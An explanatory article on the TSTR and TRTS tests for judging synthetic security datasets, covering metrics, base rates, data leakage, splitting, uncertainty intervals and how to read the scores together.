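# Train on synthetic, test on real, and the reverse: what the two tests show about synthetic security datasets

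## What the two tests are and why synthetic security data needs them

Synthetic data is artificial data made to resemble data collected from the world. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes it as a surrogate or supplement that mimics the statistical properties of real data where practical or legal limits prevent the use of the original. Security researchers use it mostly to build and test classifiers, which are programs that take in a record (such as a summary of a network connection or a prompt typed to a chatbot) and output a label such as "attack" or "benign". A classifier trained on synthetic records will have to work on real ones, so whoever makes the synthetic records needs evidence that they can substitute for real ones.

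Two tests supply much of that evidence. In *train on synthetic, test on real* (TSTR), an analyst trains a classifier only on synthetic examples and measures how well it labels real ones. In *train on real, test on synthetic* (TRTS), the analyst trains the classifier on real examples and measures how well it labels synthetic ones. TSTR is by far the better known, and *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) calls it the most common protocol for judging whether synthetic tables are useful.

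### Why researchers synthesise security data

Attacks are rare. *PHANTOM* (2025), which presents a generator of attack data, estimates that collecting enough examples of the rarest kinds would mean monitoring thousands of networks for years. Organisations share records of incidents, but these are usually anonymised or incomplete, and often lack reliable labels.

Network traffic is also harder to label than photographs of cats and dogs. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, point out that even experts struggle to say whether traffic is malicious, and that detection tools contradict one another. Labelling everything from an infected machine as an attack doesn't work either, because the machine still sends ordinary traffic.

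Privacy also limits the use of real traffic. Captured traffic contains internet addresses and the contents of messages. Removing the contents protects users but makes the data useless for any detector that reads them. In criminal investigations, chain-of-custody rules, as well as data protection law, can forbid an investigator to process the original evidence at all, according to Vela and Pellicer (2026) in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They therefore train their classifier on synthetic derivatives instead of the original evidence.

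Sharing security data can also be dangerous. Operators of smart-city systems are unlikely to release real data because they want to protect their infrastructure, according to *Bridging the Smart City Cybersecurity Data Gap Through AI-Driven Synthetic Dataset Generation* (2026). Data for classifiers that guard AI models can be dangerous because detailed harmful requests and answers could help the people the classifiers are meant to stop. For *Baszta* (2026), a Polish-language safety classifier, a language model wrote 812 short prompts about crime, sexual content and self-harm. The prompts imitate the commanding style of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its refusals) but contain no usable instructions.

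Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public datasets of network traffic and doubt that a shortage of datasets is still the main issue, because many exist that researchers don't know about. But most of the public ones contain traffic that someone staged in a laboratory, which is already one way of synthesising it.

### Three sources of synthetic security data

The first source is a generator fitted to real records. Vela and Pellicer start from CICIDS2017, a public intrusion dataset in which each row summarises one network connection. They train a generative model called CTGAN on those rows and draw new rows from it, setting a quota for benign traffic and for each type of attack. This method needs real data, and any gaps in that data carry over to the output. For example, if the real rows contain no example of an attack, the generator cannot learn to produce it.

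A simulated network, or testbed, can produce data without any prior records. Engineers connect machines, script some normal activity, launch attacks and record the result. They know which machine attacked and when, so labelling the data takes little extra work. However, Goldschmidt and Chudá report that testbeds tend to oversimplify network conditions, and they cite work showing that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets would not have achieved their purpose, or assumed an unrealistic set-up. Some researchers generate data without a network, as in *PHANTOM*, where a script produced 100,000 traffic samples in five attack categories.

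The third source is a language model that writes examples from a policy or description. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a written statement of which content is allowed and which is not. A model without refusal training writes queries across the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) extends this approach to 46 written policies split into 2,940 subcategories. It also pairs each harmful subcategory with a benign twin that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier cannot succeed by spotting alarming words. The standard weakness of the method, also described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, is that prompts a model writes freely are cleaner and more uniform than what real users type, which inflates measured accuracy.

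In practice, these sources overlap. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Data*, asked four chatbots to produce Wi-Fi traffic records from the protocol standard, papers on the attacks and a file of statistical rules. The researchers did not give the chatbots the raw data, but they had derived the rules from 100,000 rows of AWID3, the dataset they wanted to imitate, so the chatbots still received real statistics. AWID3 is itself a recording from a controlled testbed. "Real" in these tests often means only "the reference data that the analyst holds", so it is worth checking what that data was before reading any score.

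### The classifier and the measures

To test a classifier fairly, an analyst divides the labelled data into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a held-out set that it never sees during training. Without the second set, a classifier that had merely memorised its examples would look perfect. On the held-out set, every case falls into one of four groups: true positives (attacks that the classifier flags), false negatives (attacks that it misses), false positives (benign cases that it flags) and true negatives. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the counts, the basic measures are:

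- Recall, or the true-positive rate: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the classifier catches.
- False-positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that really are attacks.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. "F1-macro" is the plain average of the F1 values of the separate classes.

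Recall and the false-positive rate should be reported together, because a lower false-positive rate may mean that a detector is better or only that it misses more attacks. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) therefore requires both figures to come from the same detector, decision rule and test set.

Precision depends on something outside the classifier, namely the base rate: the share of all cases that are attacks. If the base rate is π, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

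precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, used where there is one attack for every hundred benign cases. For every 99 attacks it catches, it raises 100 false alarms, so its precision is just under 50%. With one attack per ten thousand benign cases, the same calculation gives a precision of about 1%. In a test set that is half attacks, the same detector would show a precision of 99%.

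Stefan Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem remained two decades later, when most machine-learning detectors had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred. Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, can hide the problem. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) compares two sets of twenty cases, one with ten positives and one with five. Accuracy is 0.6 on both, but precision falls from 0.6 on the first set to 0.33 on the second.

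All of these figures assume a fixed threshold. Most classifiers output a score, and the analyst chooses the threshold it must reach to raise an alarm. Two further measures cover all thresholds. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case (counting a tie as half), so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so this baseline varies between datasets. With one positive for every ten negatives, it is 0.09.

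Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is better suited to rare events. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that they mislead when attacks are more common in the test set than in reality. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the widespread belief that AUPRC is generally the better measure when classes are unequal. Reporting both, along with the base rate, seems safest.

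The warning about inflated attack rates applies to synthetic data because whoever generates the data also chooses the base rate. Kampourakis and colleagues told their chatbots to keep the proportions of AWID3, with 97% normal traffic. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method for training policy classifiers on model-written text, instead draws each example's label uniformly, so about half the examples are violations. Precision, F1 and AUPRC from two such datasets are not comparable without adjusting for the difference in base rates.

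### Four scores and three distributions

Three distributions matter here. A distribution, in this sense, says how likely each combination of input and label is.

- P is the distribution behind the real sample, the data that the analyst actually holds.
- Q is the synthetic distribution, from which the generator, simulator or language model produces its examples.
- D is the deployment distribution: what the classifier meets once it is in use.

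An analyst can train on P or on Q and test on P or on Q, which gives four scores.

| | Test on real data (P) | Test on synthetic data (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on real data (P) | TRTR: how well does this kind of classifier do when it has real data to learn from? | TRTS: do the synthetic examples deserve their labels, judged by patterns learned from real data? |
| Train on synthetic data (Q) | TSTR: do patterns learned from the synthetic data work on real cases? | TSTS: how well does the classifier do if real data enters at neither stage? |

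TRTR is the baseline for judging a TSTR score. A TSTR of 0.93 is excellent if training on real data gives 0.94 and poor if it gives 0.999. In *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026), XGBoost, a decision-tree method, labelled 93.1% of real cases correctly after training on synthetic traffic, and classifiers trained on synthetic data reached about 93% of the performance of those trained on real data. Abnormal traffic was the hardest part to imitate. This matters because detectors are built to find abnormal traffic, and an overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on it.

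TSTS is the only one of the four that someone without real data can run. Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2018), in *Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions*, describe a data holder who wants outside researchers to find the best algorithm for a task but cannot release the records. The researchers get a synthetic copy instead, and they train and test on that. *Synthetic Data* (2020) likewise treats TSTS as an imitation of what such researchers have to do. They need the better of two algorithms on the synthetic copy to also be the better one on the real data, but they cannot tell from TSTS scores whether it is.

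Mazza and Levi's results show how far TSTS and TSTR scores can differ. They trained a small language model on synthetic examples to check whether answers complied with a health policy. It scored 0.99 on a synthetic test set and 0.89 on a human-curated one. The gap was about as large before any of this training, when the model scored 0.91 and 0.80, so it more likely comes from easier synthetic test questions than from the synthetic training data.

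The table does not include D. Every network has its own users and layout, and its traffic changes over time, so a classifier can do well on P and badly in deployment. The four scores indicate how well a classifier will perform in deployment only to the extent that P resembles D.

The scores are meant to measure fidelity and utility. *Fidelity* is how closely Q matches P, inputs and labels together. *Utility* is how well the synthetic data serves a given task, such as training one kind of classifier. TSTR measures utility directly. It is less clear how much TSTR reveals about fidelity, partly because the score depends on the classifier as well as the data. Jordon and colleagues therefore define TSTR as an average over several learning algorithms, and they used twelve in their experiment.

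### Where the pair came from

The names TSTR and TRTS come from medicine. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, a paper that later authors usually cite with Esteban's name first, wanted to generate patient data that hospitals could share. Their tool was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, each improving against the other. Doctors and engineers can judge a generated photograph by eye. A generated heart-rate trace looks like noise to most people, so the authors needed a numerical test. Their procedure for TSTR runs as follows:

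1. Split the real data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the GAN on the training part only.
3. Take the labels from the training part and have the generator produce a synthetic example for each.
4. Train a classifier on the synthetic examples with those labels.
5. Score the classifier on the real test part.

If a separate validation set is available, the analyst may also use it to choose among versions of the GAN. For TRTS, the analyst trains the classifier on real data and tests it on data from the generator.

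They tried both tests on a simple problem before turning to intensive-care records, for which they reported only TSTR. They took the digits 0, 1 and 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels, and had the GAN generate each image as a sequence. They trained the GAN five times from different random starting points. The classifier's accuracy was 0.991 when trained and tested on real data, 0.975 for TSTR and 0.988 for TRTS.

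All three numbers are high, but the task is easy, so the error rates are more informative. Training on synthetic digits instead of real ones raised the error rate from 0.9% to 2.5%. The TRTS figure had an uncertainty of 0.005, which makes it indistinguishable from the baseline. The classifier trained on real digits therefore recognised nearly every generated digit as the intended one, but training on generated digits produced a somewhat less accurate classifier. One possible reason is that the generated digits were less varied, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

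Variety is also why Hyland and colleagues considered TSTR the more interesting test. GANs are prone to *mode dropping*, which means they fail to produce some of the kinds of example that occur in the real data. The TRTS score does not fall when this happens. For example, a generator might learn only one textbook port scan (a probe of a machine for open entry points) and one ordinary web request, and produce nothing but copies of these two. A classifier trained on real traffic would label every copy correctly, giving a perfect TRTS score. But a classifier trained on the copies would have no examples of password guessing or flooding attacks to learn from, so it would probably score lower on real traffic.

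The forward test had already appeared under another name. *LR-GAN*, a March 2017 paper on image generation, compared a classifier trained on generated images with one trained on real images and called the result "adversarial accuracy". It did not include the reverse test, and its main comparison scored both classifiers on the real training images rather than on a held-out set.

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, use both tests, calling TSTR GAN-train and TRTS GAN-test. They liken GAN-train to recall, because it reflects how much of the real variety a generator covers, and GAN-test to precision, because it reflects how realistic the output is. These analogies describe the generator and are separate from the classifier's own recall and precision. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) call TSTR the classification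 accuracy score. They say researchers had discovered the idea independently at least four times, and list *LR-GAN*, GAN-train, the medical paper, and a study of how GANs distort the boundaries between classes.

Security papers also use their own terms. Vela and Pellicer write S→R for TSTR and R→R for the real baseline, and Kampourakis and colleagues call the TSTR test on their Wi-Fi records "cross-domain classification."

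## Setting up a fair comparison

The recipe that Hyland and colleagues gave for TSTR leaves several decisions to the analyst, such as how to split the real data, how many synthetic records to draw and which classifier to train. A careless choice can change the score more than the quality of the synthetic data does. A fuller procedure runs as follows:

1. Write down the gap between TSTR and TRTR that will count as a pass.
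2. Split the real records into training, validation and test parts, keeping related records together.
3. Remove test records that nearly duplicate a training record.
4. Fit the generator on the training part, and use the validation part to choose among its versions.
5. Draw a synthetic training set with the size and class ratio of the real one, plus separate synthetic validation and test sets.
6. Train several kinds of classifier on each training set, fitting any preprocessing on that training set alone.
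7. Set each classifier's threshold on validation data.
8. Score every classifier on both test sets, which fills the four cells (TRTR, TSTR, TRTS and TSTS).
9. Repeat with new random seeds, and put an interval on the difference TSTR − TRTR.

### Splitting the real data

A random split is not good enough for network traffic. One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, and a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, so the classifier is tested on attacks it was trained on. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect on CICIDS2017. The best F1 for telling attacks from benign traffic was 0.997 with a random 70/30 split and 0.596 when Campos held out one whole attack campaign at a time.

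Leakage doesn't explain all of that drop. Some of the held-out campaigns used attack tools that were missing from the training data, and on a corrected version of the same dataset the whole-campaign figure was 0.949. Still, a random split inflates both TRTR and TSTR, and not necessarily by the same amount, so the gap between them becomes hard to interpret. The safer unit for the split is whatever ties records together, such as a campaign, an infected machine or a user. (Splits by time, network or attack family have a different purpose, which is to imitate deployment.)

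Even a careful split leaves some duplicates across the training and test sets. For example, criminals build many phishing sites from the same kit, and the data rarely show which kit. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, therefore leaves out any test page that is too similar to a training page. It finds them with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items without comparing every pair.

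The effect of duplicates varies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for malicious prompts whose training data overlapped with 21.3% of the prompts in one of its test sets. Removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. That is reassuring, but the test set had 1,964 prompts, so about 418 overlapped, and more than half of those were near matches that stayed in. A stricter near-match filter on the training data deleted too many harmless Russian examples that shared a topic with other prompts.

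The synthetic records need the same check against the real test set. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) compares the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Dropping synthetic documents that scored above 0.95 removed 0.3–0.8% of them, depending on the generator. The paper also reports that half of the real documents mention the name of a category, against 79–91% of the synthetic ones, so a classifier trained on the synthetic text could learn to look for the name. In this study, this difference did not by itself explain which categories gained from synthetic data.

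### Fitting the generator

A generator carries information from its training records into its output. If those records include the test records, the synthetic data contain information about the test set, and the TSTR score comes out too high.

In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of test-data leakage in chemistry, where the task is to identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. They trained a model on real spectra plus synthetic ones from a simulator. When neither the simulator's training data nor its output included the test molecules, the model ranked the right molecule first in 40.3% of cases. Adding the test data to the simulator's training data raised this to 43.4%. Keeping the test data out of training but using the simulator to generate spectra of the test molecules gave 43.2%, and both leaks together gave 47.0%. So an analyst has to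 check both what the generator was trained on and what it was used to generate.

The leak can be much larger, and a search for duplicates may miss it. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) started from 170 real bugs in Java programs, each paired with its repair. The researchers gave a language model one or two of these pairs at a time and had it write similar ones, 4,275 in all. They then trained classifiers to tell whether a single piece of code was the buggy or the repaired version. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.83 when tested on the same real pairs the language model had been given as examples. Its AUROC fell to 0.57 when the researchers removed from the training data every synthetic pair descended from the bugs under test.

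Training on real pairs gave about 0.64, so synthetic data looked far better than real data with the leak but was somewhat worse without it. Yet the language model had copied nothing outright. The most similar synthetic and real pieces of code scored only 0.448, on a scale where 1 means they share all their five-token sequences.

Recording where each synthetic item came from does work. Thapa, Katwal and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Free Cross-Validated Stacking*, made five synthetic variants of each real photograph and recorded which original each variant came from. In cross-validation, each part of the data is held out in turn, and a filter drops the variants of the held-out photographs. Eslamloo and Roy did the same with bugs, and their program stops with an error if it can't trace an item. The filter only works for generators that start from identifiable examples. A GAN blends all of its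 training records, so the analyst has to refit it without the held-out part each time.

A language model may have seen the test set during pretraining, however the data is split. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for attacks on language models, warns that public collections of prompt-injection attacks (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input) are almost certainly in the pretraining data of modern models. The warning concerns detectors built on those models, but the same problem may affect a language model that writes synthetic attacks. One remedy is to test on kinds of attack that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

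The choice of generator version needs its own data. Hyland and colleagues saved a synthetic dataset every 50 passes through the training data, 20 in total, and chose among them by cross-validation. They used only three of their seven prediction tasks for this, because future users might have tasks of their own. Choosing by test score would have been easier and wrong. Suppose that all 20 versions were equally good and that each test score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score would still be nearly two points too high on average. (The errors of real versions overlap, because they share test records, so the inflation is usually smaller.)

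### Making the cells comparable

A generator can produce any number of records, but comparing a classifier trained on 100,000 synthetic records with one trained on 2,000 real ones mixes the effect of quantity with the effect of quality. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) compares only classifiers trained on equal numbers of synthetic images. An analyst who plans to use a larger synthetic set in practice can report results for that set as well.

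The ratio of attacks to benign records matters just as much. Suppose attacks make up 1% of the real training records and half of the synthetic ones. The odds of an attack are 1 to 99 in the real set and 1 to 1 in the synthetic set, so a well-calibrated classifier trained on the synthetic set gives odds that are 99 times too high. A connection with a 1% chance of being an attack gets a score of 50%. At a fixed threshold, the classifier will raise far too many alarms, however realistic the individual records are. The original TSTR recipe avoids this because the synthetic labels come from the real data. Analysts can rebalance the classes if they do so in both training sets and leave the test sets alone. The real and synthetic test sets should also have the same base rate, because precision and AUPRC depend on it.

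Preprocessing counts as part of training. Many classifiers need inputs on a common scale, so analysts subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Computing these statistics on all the data lets the test records influence training. This is a form of data snooping, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists among ten common pitfalls in security machine learning.

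For TSTR, the analyst also has to compute the scaling from the synthetic training set and apply it unchanged to the real test records. If a generator makes every connection last ten times too long, standardising the synthetic and real data separately removes that error before training, so it doesn't lower the TSTR score.

A result for one kind of classifier may not hold for others. *Synthetic Data* describes a synthetic set on which logistic regression does about as well as on real data, while random forests do much worse. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so the report should list each classifier separately. When Campos trained on CICIDS2017 and tested on its 2018 successor, F1 was 0.78 for a random forest, 0.52 for AdaBoost (another method based on decision trees) and 0.38 for XGBoost, although XGBoost had done better than the random forest within the 2017 data. The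 intensive-care results of Hyland and colleagues come only from random forests, so they may not hold for other classifiers.

An analyst who tries several thresholds on the test set and reports the best result has fitted one more parameter to the test set. Thapa and colleagues made a similar mistake in earlier work, when they used the same images to tune the weights for combining several models and to report accuracy. When they used separate images for the two steps, the combination scored 0.681 and the best single model scored 0.694 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true outlines. Combining the models therefore gave no improvement.

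For TSTR, the detector's threshold can be set on synthetic or real validation data. Using synthetic data tests whether someone with no real data could have built a working detector, while using real data tests only whether the synthetic records are good enough to train on. Both tests are fair, but the report has to state which data was used.

TRTS can also suffer from leakage, because the generator and the real-trained classifier both learn from the real training part. If the generator copies its training records, the classifier labels records it was trained on, and the TRTS score is too high. Hyland and colleagues tested for copying by checking whether their generator could reproduce training records more closely than test records. On handwritten digits, they found no significant difference. With enough real data, a stricter solution is to fit the generator on one half of the training part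 and train the TRTS classifier on the other.

### Choosing the measure

The intensive-care results from 2017 show how much depends on the measure. Hyland and colleagues took 17,693 patients and used four vital signs from their first four hours in intensive care. A random forest then had to predict whether a vital sign would cross a danger line during the next hour. Four of the seven tasks came out like this:

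| Event in the next hour | Base rate | AUROC, TRTR | AUROC, TSTR | AUPRC, TRTR | AUPRC, TSTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 70 | 39% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Heart rate below 70 | 26% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Breathing rate above 20 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Blood pressure above 110 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

AUROC fell by about the same amount on both blood-pressure tasks, but AUPRC fell by 0.15 for low pressure and 0.44 for high pressure.

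The difference comes from the number of negatives. An AUROC of 0.96 means that a positive case ranks, on average, below 4% of the negatives, and an AUROC of 0.87 means that it ranks below 13%. At a base rate of 5%, there are 1,900 negatives for every 100 positives, so the average positive has 76 negatives ranked above it after training on real data and 247 after training on synthetic data. At a base rate of 39%, there are only 156 negatives for every 100 positives, and the same calculation gives about 6 and 20, so false alarms are a much smaller problem.

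The paper's abstract describes the loss from synthetic training as minor, which seems fair for heart rate. But for high blood pressure, precision averaged over all levels of recall fell by half, and few hospitals would call that minor. Most attacks make up less than 5% of traffic, so judging a security dataset by AUROC alone could hide a larger loss.

Averages over attack types can also hide failures. On UNSW-NB15, another public intrusion dataset, Campos trained a random forest to classify traffic by type. Its recall was 80.5% when common types counted for more and 38.2% when every type counted equally. On CICIDS2017, the multiclass model identified none of the infiltration records. A sensible report gives the overall measures and the recall for each attack type at a false-positive rate acceptable to the operators.

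### Uncertainty and the pass mark

A TSTR score depends on the random seeds of the generator and the classifier, and on which real records are in the test set. Repeating the training shows only the variation due to the seeds. In Eslamloo and Roy's second task, a model sees two versions of a piece of code and picks the buggy one. One model's accuracy stayed between 68.5% and 71.5% over five runs. But the 95% interval for a typical single run, which reflects the choice of test pairs, was about eight points wide. The test set had only 170 pairs, and its small size was the main source of uncertainty. They also had only one synthetic corpus, so their intervals leave out any variation between generator runs. A fuller design fits the generator several times, trains several classifiers on each output, and reports the variation between generator runs separately.

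The quantity that needs an interval is the difference TSTR − TRTR. Both classifiers face the same real test records, so a paired bootstrap works well:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the real test records, with replacement.
2. Score both classifiers on it and note the difference.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Pairing helps because a test set with many hard cases lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. If the records come in groups, the analyst should draw whole groups, just as Eslamloo and Roy kept the two orderings of each code pair together.

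Suppose the analyst decided in advance that training on synthetic data may lower recall by at most two points. The synthetic data pass if the whole interval for the difference in recall lies above −2 points. If the measured difference is −1 and the interval runs from −5 to +3, the result is inconclusive. Many papers would report it as "no significant difference" and treat it as a pass, which makes it easier to pass with a small test set. An analyst who chooses the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any gap look acceptable. A better starting point for the margin is the number of extra missed attacks the operator could tolerate.

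The number of real attacks needed depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the n real attacks in the test set, the 95% interval on the difference in recall is roughly ±1.96√(d/n). With 5% disagreement and 300 attacks, that is ±2.5 points, which is too wide to show that TSTR recall is at most two points below TRTR recall unless TSTR happens to score higher. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point at the same disagreement rate takes about 1,900 attacks.

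### What a handful of real attacks can prove

Sometimes a classifier misses no attacks at all in the test set. That doesn't make its miss rate zero. If the true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To claim a miss rate under 1%, an analyst needs about 300 real attacks with no misses (the exact minimum is 299). A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires roughly 475 attacks.

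Public datasets often fall far short of this for the rarer attacks. CICIDS2017 has 21 records of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form. If all 21 went into the test set and the classifier caught every one, the miss rate could still be 13%. A 30% test split would hold about six of them, and the bound would be 39%. (For such small numbers the exact formula is better than 3/n, which gives 50%.)

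The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the records are independent. The same dataset has 251,723 records of denial-of-service attacks, but they come from only five attack runs. For a claim about the next run, n is closer to 5 than to 251,723. Even if the detector caught all five runs, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 45%.

### Deciding with few real evaluations

When each real test case is expensive, it makes sense to test in small batches and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because an analyst who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will get false positives too often. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that does allow it, the adaptive e-process sign-flip test (aeSFT). It tests whether adding a synthetic set to a given real training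 set improves the classifier, which is slightly different from what TSTR tests.

The analyst trains one model on the real data and another on the real and synthetic data together. For each fresh real test case, the analyst subtracts the second model's loss (its error on that case) from the first's. The result, δ, is positive when the synthetic data helped. The method assumes that if the synthetic data had no overall effect, δ is symmetrically distributed around zero, so flipping the signs of the differences at random should not change their distribution.

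The test turns this into a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1:

1. Draw a batch of real test cases and compute the average δ.
2. Flip the sign of each δ at random and compute the average again. The bet wins if the flipped average is lower than the original.
3. Multiply the wealth by a payoff chosen so that, if the synthetic data are useless, the expected wealth stays the same. With a 10% error limit, a win in the first round multiplies it by 1.93 and a loss by 0.07. Both are equally likely under the assumption, and they average to 1.
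4. Keep flipping until the batch has cut the wealth it started with by half or more, or until further wins add almost nothing.
5. Carry the wealth over to a new batch, which is 20% larger if the last one went badly.
6. Declare the synthetic data useful as soon as the wealth reaches 10. If the real cases run out first, make no claim.

Because the payoffs are fair, if the synthetic data are useless in the sense assumed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however many batches the analyst draws. A threshold of 10 therefore limits the chance of a false claim to 10%. A very clear case needs only one batch, because 19 wins in a row are enough.

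Tao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated classification problems with at most 2,000 test cases each. With their recommended settings, aeSFT identified 61% of the useful synthetic sets, after 1,024 test cases on average, and wrongly approved about 3% of the useless ones. On a task of scheduling network packets, it identified 66% of the useful sets after only 16 test episodes, by which point a sequential test of the average loss had found almost none. On a third task, predicting maps of radio signal strength with squared error as the loss, aeSFT identified 57 of 123 useful sets after 50 maps, while the rival test found 4 after 400. The advantage disappeared with a loss that cannot exceed 1, which suits the rival test better. None of the experiments used security data.

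Since aeSFT missed about two-fifths of the useful sets in the first experiment, a failure to reach the threshold is weak evidence against a synthetic set. Relying on a success requires the symmetry assumption and the assumption that synthetic data cannot make the average loss worse. Security data could easily violate both. Suppose the synthetic records reduce the loss by 0.01 on 999 cases in 1,000 but raise it by 20 on the remaining one, a rare attack that the classifier now confidently classifies as benign. The records do harm on average, but a batch of 200 test cases has an 82% chance of containing no such attack, in which case the synthetic data would pass aeSFT. The test of the average loss needs a known upper limit on the loss and usually more real cases, but it avoids both assumptions, so it seems the better choice for rare attacks.

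## Reading the scores together

Comparing TSTR and TRTS with the TRTR baseline gives two gaps, and their sizes narrow down what may be wrong with the synthetic data.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| TSTR and TRTS both near TRTR | Good synthetic data, copies of the training data, or a fault confined to a rare attack family | Scores for each family, then a memorisation test |
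| TRTS near TRTR, TSTR well below | Missing kinds of example, examples that are too easy, or an artefact that gives away the label | Coverage, and TSTR at several synthetic set sizes |
| TSTR near TRTR, TRTS well below | Noise or artefacts that don't spoil training | A classifier that tells real records from synthetic ones |
| Both well below TRTR | Wrong labels or unrealistic inputs | The same classifier, with and without the labels |
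| TRTS above TRTR | Memorised records, or overly typical ones | A memorisation test, then density and coverage |

These patterns are only clues. A generator can have several faults at once, and matching scores don't prove that the two distributions match.

### Recognisable examples that lack variety

In 2018, Shmelkov and colleagues provided the clearest evidence that the two scores respond to different faults. They damaged real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated the result as if a generator had produced it. When they kept only part of the training set, TSTR (their GAN-train) fell but TRTS (their GAN-test) did not. The classifier had fewer images to learn from, but the remaining images were as recognisable as before.

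Replacing random pixels with black or white dots had the opposite effect. As the share of replaced pixels rose from 1% to 20%, TRTS fell from 82% to 15%, while TSTR barely changed.

They also added faint noise to the whole training set and to a random 5,000 of its images. TRTS was 95% for both, but TSTR was 91% for the full set and 80% for the smaller one. The Fréchet inception distance, a popular measure of how different two sets of images are, was 27.1 and 29.6 respectively. Nobody could tell from that distance alone whether the smaller set had worse images or less variety.

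Real generators give messier results. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a GAN called SNGAN had a TSTR of 9.3% and a TRTS of 39.5%, against a TRTR of 59.1%. Shmelkov and colleagues concluded that the images were good but much less varied than real ones. The gap between TSTR and TRTS supports their conclusion about variety, but the TRTS was also about 20 points below the TRTR baseline, so many of the images were probably poor examples of their class.

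People can easily miss such differences. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, SNGAN had a TSTR of 45.0% and another GAN had 26.7%. Five volunteers compared pairs of images from the two and picked SNGAN's as the more realistic in only 230 of 500 cases.

Better image quality has not solved the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model produced 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, from prompts that gave only the class name. The TRTR baseline was 73.0%. TSTR was 45.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, and 9.9% for Qwen-Image, released in 2025. The newer models generally followed prompts more closely but made worse training data, although the decline was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0, released in 2024, reached 39.4%, more than any of the 2023 models.

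By contrast, classifiers trained on real photographs labelled the synthetic images comparatively well, so TRTS was much higher than TSTR. TSTS was higher still, rising from 79.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 97.9% for Qwen-Image, well above what the same kind of classifier achieved with real data. Someone who had only the Qwen images would have thought the task was almost solved. One likely reason for the rise is that newer models tend to put the object in the centre of the picture, clearly visible, against a plain or blurred background.

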